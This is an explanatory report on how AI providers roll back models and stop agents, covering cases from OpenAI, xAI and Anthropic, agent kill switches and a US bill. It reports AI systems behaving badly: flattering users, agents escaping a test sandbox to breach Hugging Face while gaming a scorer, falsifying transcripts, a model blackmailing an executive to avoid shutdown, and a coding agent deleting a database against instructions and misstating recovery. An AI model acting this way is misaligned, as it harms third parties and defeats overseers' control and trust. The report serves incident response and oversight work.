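Routing requests to an earlier model is quick only if that model is still loaded on enough machines. If a provider has moved 1,000 servers to a new version and can reload 100 at a time, with each batch taking 20 minutes, reverting them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes even if nothing goes wrong.

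A rollback may also not last if the provider retrains the model automatically on recent data. If corrupted data spoiled the new version, the next retraining will probably spoil it again. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining after such a rollback until the data look normal or a long time limit expires. Policies that kept retraining scored higher on the data stream they chose to test this, so the block is supported more by reasoning than by test results.

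Ansari rates 15 of 20 mechanisms for controlling a model in use as "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. These include filters, rate limits, access control and an off-switch. The off-switch covers slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform, and all four providers offer it only in part. Changing the system prompt is not listed as a separate mechanism. Ansari worked from product documents, which describe procedures but don't show how long a stop takes, so an assessor needs drills or real incidents to measure that.

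### OpenAI's reversal of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days had to restore the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, calls the updated model overly flattering and agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that seriously harmed one user in 10,000 could have affected 50,000 people.

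The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the fault arose. In the last part of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

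Before release, the updated model generally did well in offline tests, which use prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' ratings, and it relied on the ratings.

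| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout began |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback began |
| About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finished, some 24 hours after it began |

OpenAI says the prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm, but gives no measurement. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Changing the prompt first was sensible because it gave users some relief about a day and a half before the rollback finished.

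OpenAI rolled out the update too fast. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, but only after every user had the update. If it had held the update at 5% of users for those two days, about 25 million weekly users would still have had it, more than enough to produce complaints, and everyone else would have kept the earlier version.

### When users like the fault

A canary release depends on a measurement that gets worse when the software does. OpenAI's A/B tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers. Sycophancy therefore raised these scores, when they needed to fall to reveal the fault.

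In a hypothetical test, users approve of 80% of the old model's answers and 84% of the flattering model's. With 10,000 ratings for each, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, so operators following the canary rule would extend the release. That decision would be wrong, and more traffic would only make them more confident in it.

The test was also too similar to the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the model would probably receive more of them whether its answers had improved or only become more pleasing. Operators need at least one measurement that was not used in training.

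Before releasing a new model, developers could test it for flattery by writing 500 prompts in which a user proposes an obviously bad plan, then counting how often the old and new models endorse the plan. If the old model endorses 40 plans and the new one 90, the increase is far larger than chance would produce. But this kind of test only catches faults that the developers thought to look for.

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and a trial phase for volunteers, and to let doubts about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. The last promise matters most, because the testers were the only people to notice anything before the release. Without a definite rule, though, the next team under pressure may again trust the A/B results over the testers' doubts. For instance, if two of ten testers independently report that something is wrong, the release could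 wait until someone outside the team has read 200 of the model's conversations.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better measure than a rating given seconds after an answer, but it takes weeks to collect, so it is more useful for deciding whether to keep a model than whether to release it.

### Grok and Claude in the summer of 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a software update made late on 7 July. The update had restored obsolete instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The instructions stayed active for about 16 hours. xAI switched off the bot's replies on X and then removed the old code.

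Restoring an earlier model would not have helped, because xAI found no fault in the model. An update had reactivated something that engineers should have deleted, as happened at Knight Capital. In May, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt for posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. Changes to prompts therefore need the same review and staged rollout as other configuration changes.

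The faults affecting Anthropic's Claude models that summer were much harder to see. From early August, users complained that the models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models.

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to the load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so their next messages were likely to go there too, and an average rate doesn't show this repeated harm to the same users. Willison (2025) quotes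 a status notice of 9 September that described the fault as affecting only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. An older workaround had hidden this fault, but engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

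| Fault | Active | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 to about 29 April | About 5 days | Return to the earlier model |
| Grok's obsolete instructions | 7 to 8 July | About 16 hours | Replies switched off, old code removed |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | 30 days until the fix first went out | Corrected routing |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August to 2 September | 8 days | Rollback of the setting |
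| Claude: wrong word choice | Late August to 12 September | Over two weeks for the last model rolled back | Rollback of the code |

The durations differ mostly because some faults were more visible than others. Grok's posts were public and unmistakable, and the flattery was apparent within a weekend. Anthropic's faults were harder to spot because users reported different symptoms on different platforms, many others saw nothing wrong, and the first reports looked like the usual variation in feedback.

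Anthropic used canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its score on a whole task barely changes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations with faulty answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

A list of recent changes beside the graph of complaints would have helped. But because there were three faults at once, reversing any one change would have removed only some of the symptoms, and engineers could easily have concluded that a correct rollback had failed. Providers can avoid some of this confusion by sending the same prompts to every kind of server and comparing the answers, since the weights should behave much the same everywhere. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said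 it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

The rollout of the repair was also slow. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and to Amazon's by the 18th. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), had marked the incident as resolved on the 17th. A provider whose model runs on several clouds should record the time to stop separately for each.

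### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

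The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

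The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A provider can block only groups it can identify from its records. If it expects orders that apply to one country or one kind of customer, it has to collect the necessary information beforehand, which reduces users' privacy somewhat.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a rare case in which someone outside the company timed a model's removal from service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 pm Eastern time as when the order arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time it spent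 on each step of reading the order, deciding what to do and carrying it out.

Anthropic's other models kept working. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, summarises the company's notice to developers. New sessions in Anthropic's own products would automatically use the customer's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' programs would also fail with an error, so those companies had to change their software.

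The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter without changing the model's weights, and says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Withdrawing the whole model took less than five hours, but restoring it with a better filter took over two weeks. The broadest control can be the fastest if a narrower one doesn't exist yet. A provider could prepare an intermediate step, such as sending all requests about computer security to an older model while engineers train the filter. That step would not have satisfied this order, which covered every use by a foreign national.

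It is doubtful that the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and those models remained available. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argued that companies could hardly release any advanced model if each isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal. This argument is persuasive for minor jailbreaks, but it doesn't establish how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal.

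Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The draft doesn't give a score at which a company should withdraw the model, so it doesn't settle that decision before an emergency.

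### The cost to people who depend on a model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

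This was a product decision, not a response to danger, but a company that expects an outcry is likely to hesitate before withdrawing a model in an emergency too. Keeping the previous model available for a few months makes the decision easier because users can switch to it. It also gives the provider two models to maintain and, if necessary, stop.

Providers normally announce retirements in advance. Ansari notes that OpenAI promises in its documents to send an e-mail and add an entry to a public page. An emergency withdrawal comes without such notice, so a business has to prepare its own substitute. National Law Review advises companies to look for every place their software calls a restricted model, including test systems, fallback settings and aliases (names such as "latest" that can point to a different model after an update).

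Replacing a model may take more than changing its name in the settings, because another model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose an insurer uses one model to sort 20,000 claims a day. If the substitute puts 3% of its answers in a form the insurer's software can't read, staff have to sort 600 claims a day by hand, or 10,800 over 18 days. The insurer could find the problem beforehand by sending 1% of its claims to the substitute every week. A substitute from a different provider would also protect the insurer against a suspended account or an order that covers a whole company.

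### A proposal from 2023

Before any of these incidents, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a plan for handling them, adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. It lists measures a developer could take after release: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. It also recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams for such emergencies, tell customers in advance that these measures may be necessary, and agree on a common approach across the industry.

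Providers now have most of the tools, as Ansari's survey shows. Anthropic's usage policy warns customers that it may slow, suspend or end their access. The company is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. For Fable 5, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), which reprints the company's statement. This should ease the problem engineers had in 2025, when they could not see the conversations they needed, though Anthropic acknowledges that the policy has a real downside with customers.

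Providers have made the least progress on a common approach. The scale for jailbreaks is still a draft, and it would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's instructions or Claude's misrouted requests, since none of them involved a jailbreak. Providers could start by agreeing to publish how long they took to detect each serious incident, decide what to do and act. OpenAI and Anthropic have given enough dates to reconstruct some of these times, but in different forms and only after the event.

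### Weights that others have downloaded

O'Brien and his co-authors limited their proposal to models that developers host, because most of its measures don't work once a developer has published the weights. Anyone can then download the file, run it and pass it on. The developer can take down the download page, but that only stops new downloads from that page. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% agree to delete it, 100 copies remain, and people can make thousands more from each.

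The other controls fail for the same reason. Whoever runs a downloaded model writes its system prompt, decides whether to use a filter and sets any limit on its use. A developer could package the model with a program that needs daily permission from a central server, like the lease that can stop a disconnected payment program. But the user could delete that check or load the weights into another program. Training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but Ansari cites research in which further training removed this safeguard.

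Cloud companies can still stop hosting an open model, and law-abiding businesses may replace it if its licence or a regulator requires them to. These steps reach the users who are easiest to find. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor a model on a private computer that isn't connected to any service, and suggests hardware controls instead. Such controls would have to cover an enormous number of existing machines and would be hard to aim at one model.

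A developer therefore can't roll back a release of model weights. It can lower the risk by first offering the model as a hosted service to growing groups of users for several months, and publishing the weights only if no serious fault appears. Such a trial would probably expose a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days. It can't show what people will do with the model once they have removed its safeguards, so the developer also has to test a version without safeguards before publishing the weights.

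## Stopping AI agents that act on other systems

Withdrawing a hosted model prevents new answers, but an AI agent may already have acted on earlier ones. To run an agent, a program sends the model a goal and a record of events so far. The model replies with the next action, and the program carries it out through a tool such as a browser, a database or a bank account. The program then sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats. Killing the program ends the loop, but anything the agent has started on other systems can continue.

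### What continues after the agent stops

Suppose a shop has an agent that reorders stock. In one hour it places 30 orders, schedules a nightly job to repeat them, starts two more agents to compare prices, and saves a supplier's password in a shared folder. An engineer then notices that the agent is ordering a hundred times more stock than it should and kills its process. The 30 orders are still in the suppliers' systems. The nightly job still runs at midnight, because the scheduler doesn't depend on the agent. The other two agents keep working, and any program that finds the password can use it.

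The agent itself may also restart after it is stopped. Companies often run programs under a supervisor process that restarts them after a crash, and the supervisor may treat a killed program as one that crashed. If instructions are still waiting in a queue, the new copy will carry them out.

### The order of the steps

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, to be replaced later by formal guidance. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, it tells operators to make sure they can always "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that this means cutting both the agent's network access and its link to the model. A full response has three more steps after these cuts and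 the revoking of credentials:

| Step | What it achieves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut network access and the link to the model | The agent can't reach other systems or get new decisions | Jobs already running elsewhere |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Nobody can act through the agent's accounts | Passwords it found and accounts it created |
| 3. Stop processes and prevent restarts | The agent, its helpers and its scheduled jobs end | Copies that nobody has listed |
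| 4. Find out what it did | Staff know what needs repair | Actions missing from the records |
| 5. Repair the damage | Users and outsiders get working systems back | Effects that nobody can reverse |

Responders should cut off the agent's network access first because one firewall rule can block the agent whatever credentials it holds, while finding and revoking 40 credentials might take an hour. They should keep their own connection to the machines open, or they will lock themselves out. They should also copy the logs and disks before deleting anything, since they will need them for the fourth step.

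Revoking a credential doesn't always work immediately. Some services accept a login token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A copied token that lasts 24 hours could therefore remain usable for up to a day, and a 15-minute lifetime would shorten that risk. The NCSC recommends short-lived credentials and a separate identity for each agent. An agent that uses an engineer's account is harder to stop, because revoking the account also locks out the engineer, and the logs don't show which of them did what.

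Operators also have to decide how closely people will supervise the agent. The NCSC distinguishes agents with a human in, on or out of the loop, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). A person in the loop approves each step, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and when the human is out of the loop, the agent acts alone. Watching is weak protection against a fast agent. If the agent acts once a second and the person needs five minutes to notice a problem, the agent will have taken 300 more actions by then. The NCSC also warns operators not to rely on safety features built into the model.

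### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack, in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. The agents got past their restrictions and reached the internet. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

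Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

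OpenAI's technical report gives enough times to reconstruct the response. The times below are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run, but on-call staff advised that it need not be stopped |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
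| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers, and blocked new runs |
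| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down another copy from that family |

The first run was stopped more than eight and a half days after the first confirmed break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack by then without knowing who was responsible. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. OpenAI's shutdown on 19 July therefore came too late to shorten the attack on Hugging Face, but it did end a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

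The NCSC advises operators to make it easy for others to see whose agent is contacting them. A clear label naming the operator might have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI on 11 July. But agents that use other people's accounts, as these did, can act without that label, so operators also need to record all outgoing traffic.

Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account about eight hours after the agents created it. A stop within 30 minutes of the alert would have come before both actions.

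The earlier alert is more troubling because responders on 27 June correctly traced the activity to the test but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Stopping that run alone might not have prevented the attack, because the agents METR studied came from runs launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the test stopped until it understood what had happened. It repaired the shared service before restarting the test, but agents found a new way out within about a day.

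Ending the earlier agents' runs did not remove the key material they had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. The key could create new credentials, so deleting accounts one at a time would not have been enough. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

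The copy discovered on 29 July had gone unnoticed for six days after the reported shutdown, perhaps partly because it received little traffic. Operators should therefore check a list of running models against an independent record, such as processor use or the log of requests to each model.

### Finding out what the agents did

Agents can falsify their own records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. An investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent can't edit, such as network logs kept on another machine. The volume of transcripts is also a problem. METR had about 1,300 very long ones and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

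Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. They instead used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Running it locally also kept stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. A team that expects to use AI in an investigation should test its chosen model on old attack logs beforehand.

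Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

OpenAI has since set a rule for the decision that went wrong in June. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule is sound because it makes stopping the default. The company is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type across the company, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR did not review the company's response or its planned repairs.

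### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

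On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Tool use makes a model an agent, so this pause came closer than any of the others to a general stop for agents.

That pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The statement doesn't mention tool use separately, but training an agent normally involves tools, so that part of the pause has very probably ended too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and testing.

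Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and some reached the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they found. It says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though harder routes may exist. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so repairs to other companies' systems extend well beyond Hugging Face.

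### Agents that react to being stopped

Unlike ordinary faulty software, an agent may change what it does in response to an attempt to stop it.

The July incident supports this to some extent. Agents got round a repaired service within about a day, and on 19 July they obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, which could in principle have helped them evade it. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents reacted once alarms were raised, though the institute attached caveats to the result. Vallas's *Containing AI agents of chaos* mentions a model that, when about to be shut down, tried to blackmail an executive. The test used an invented company, so it shows that a model can behave this way but is little evidence of how often one would in normal work.

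There is also evidence against giving this danger too much weight today. METR explains the July attack as an attempt by the agents to get a passing score, and OpenAI's timeline records no attempt by agents to resist the shutdown that began on 19 July. Staff decisions caused far more delay than any countermeasure by the agents.

The stop mechanism should run on machines and accounts that the agent can't reach, and it should work without the agent's cooperation. Responders can reasonably start by telling the agent to stop, but they should cut its network access without waiting for a reply.

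### Products sold as agent kill switches

Security companies, including CrowdStrike and JetStream, now market kill switches for agents. Buyers should treat these companies' descriptions as sales claims until they have tested the products on their own agents, and should not count features that are only planned.

Where such a product runs determines what it can stop. Software installed on a company's computers can kill a process there, but not an agent on a supplier's server. A gateway between agents and their tools can block any request sent through it, but an agent with a direct connection to a tool can bypass it. A product that manages logins can disable the accounts it has on record. None can recall an order that a supplier has already accepted.

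A fast switch also saves little time if nobody knows when to use it. If staff take two hours to notice a misbehaving agent and five minutes to stop it, a product that cuts the five minutes to one second shortens the incident by only 4%. OpenAI's experience supports the criticism that detection is the harder part, although on 27 June the tool did detect the activity and people misjudged it. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security, says somebody must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". He too works for a vendor, but the July incident supports his point.

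Automatic detection also produces false alarms, and if harmful tasks are rare, most alarms may be false, as with canary releases. Stopping a task that is only reading files does little harm, so the product can stop it automatically. If a task is halfway through a set of payments, the product might block new payments and call a person.

A product that can stop every agent at once can also cause an outage if it acts on a faulty rule. Buyers should test new detection rules on a few agents first, as they would any other change. Even with a good product, they still need to limit in advance what an agent can do. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said after the summer's incidents that relying on detection afterwards "will not be enough".

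### Undoing what an agent has done

In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and he had told the agent not to make any changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it using Replit's rollback.

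A kill switch would not have helped once the deletion had run. The model could disregard the instruction to change nothing, but an account with permission to read and not delete would have blocked the command. Lemkin nearly lost the data a second time because he believed the agent, so staff should get recovery information from the database or its backups, not from the agent that caused the damage. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

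Restoring a database requires a backup that the agent can't delete. Vallas, who works for a security company, describes an agent at PocketOS that tried to fix what looked like a configuration problem and wiped the customer database and its backups in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. Backups should belong to a separate account, with a waiting period before anyone can delete them.

The way back depends on the kind of action:

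| Action | Preparation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete records | Take a snapshot before the task | Restoring it also removes other people's later changes |
| Change a setting | Save the old value | Other systems may have come to depend on the new one |
| Pay or place an order | Prepare a compensating transaction | The other party may refuse |
| Send a message | Hold it for ten minutes | Nobody can recall it afterwards |
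| Publish private data | Require a person's approval | The person may approve without reading |

A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. Before the agent takes each action, its program should record how to offset it. If the agent booked a hall, paid a deposit and invited 200 people, staff normally withdraw the invitations first, then ask for the deposit back, then cancel the hall. Each refund needs its own reference number, so that a retry after an error doesn't pay it twice.

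Approval works only if people receive few enough requests to read them. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and only the 1% that are irreversible need approval, a person gets 20 requests. If the agent asked about all 2,000, the person would probably start clicking through them, as Citigroup's trader did with his 711 warnings. Each request should show the exact effect of the action, such as "delete 1,206 customer records", rather than the agent's summary of its plan.

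*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other national security agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Information Security Buzz reports that the guidance also puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Limiting agents to such tasks would rule out many of the uses that companies want them for, but a company can start with these tasks and widen an agent's permissions as it shows that it can undo each new type of action.

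### The stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an operator orders working agents to stop, then checks that the agents and everything they started have stopped. The shop could run a drill on a copy of its ordering system, with a fake supplier. Beforehand, an engineer has the agent place some orders, start a helper, schedule a job for half an hour later and save a password in a shared folder. The person on duty is told only that an agent is ordering too much.

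The engineer records how long that person takes to cut the agent's access, revoke its credentials and stop its processes. Everybody then waits to see whether the scheduled job still runs. If it places an order after half an hour, the drill has failed, even if the agent itself stopped quickly. The engineer also tries the saved password, restarts the machine to see whether the agent comes back, and looks for requests to the model from any copy that was not on the list.

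In the last part, staff use the logs to work out what the agent did, then reverse it. Suppose the engineer knows the agent placed 30 orders. If staff find 28 and cancel 26, they have missed two and failed to reverse two more. These counts are more useful than the time taken to kill the process. The fake supplier should refuse at least one cancellation so that staff have to decide whom to call.

The shop should repeat the drill for every tool the agent can use, and again whenever the agent gains a new one. It should also hold a drill while the agent's usual supervisor is away. Each drill should include restarting the agent, with a named person confirming that the cause of the shutdown is fixed and that old credentials no longer work before the agent gets its access back.

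## Laws and bills that require an off switch for AI

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to hold drills like these. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced several bills that would require an off switch for AI. The European Union already has a law requiring a stop function in some AI systems, but the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027. To judge such a law or bill, it helps to ask whether it sets a trigger for the stop, names who decides, requires a measured time to stop, and requires regular tests.

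### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, put forward the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

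The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt until at least the year after its release. The Secretary could close this gap, because the bill lets the department update the definitions every year.

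Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from producing answers, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents some of these milder steps as duties, but the bill lets the Secretary decide whether to require them. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would be due 90 days after the binding rule, so companies might have to build the switch before the standards are published.

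If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the department can order the company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company operates the switch itself.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The Secretary issues an order | None |
| The company saves the weights and records, notifies users and confirms it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
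| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court for review | 60 days after the order |

The bill's fifteen-day deadline for a report is long for software that acts in seconds. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days. The bill also requires a company to stop its system as soon as practicable but sets no limit in minutes or hours. A company that has rehearsed might need ten minutes, while one that hasn't could take half a day and still claim to have complied.

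The department would have to verify by audit or inspection that a company had obeyed an order, but the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand. One clause weakens the incentive to test, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company never tested its switch and an unnoticed bug made it fail in an emergency, the company could fix the bug three weeks later and argue that it had broken no rule.

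Penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might be willing to pay it for a few days while contesting the order.

### Which incidents would count

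The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

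The first has a high threshold, but the last has almost none. Under a literal reading, a shopping agent that ordered goods nobody wanted could count as a loss-of-control scenario. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over a few unwanted orders. Companies would still have to guess which of many small failures to report.

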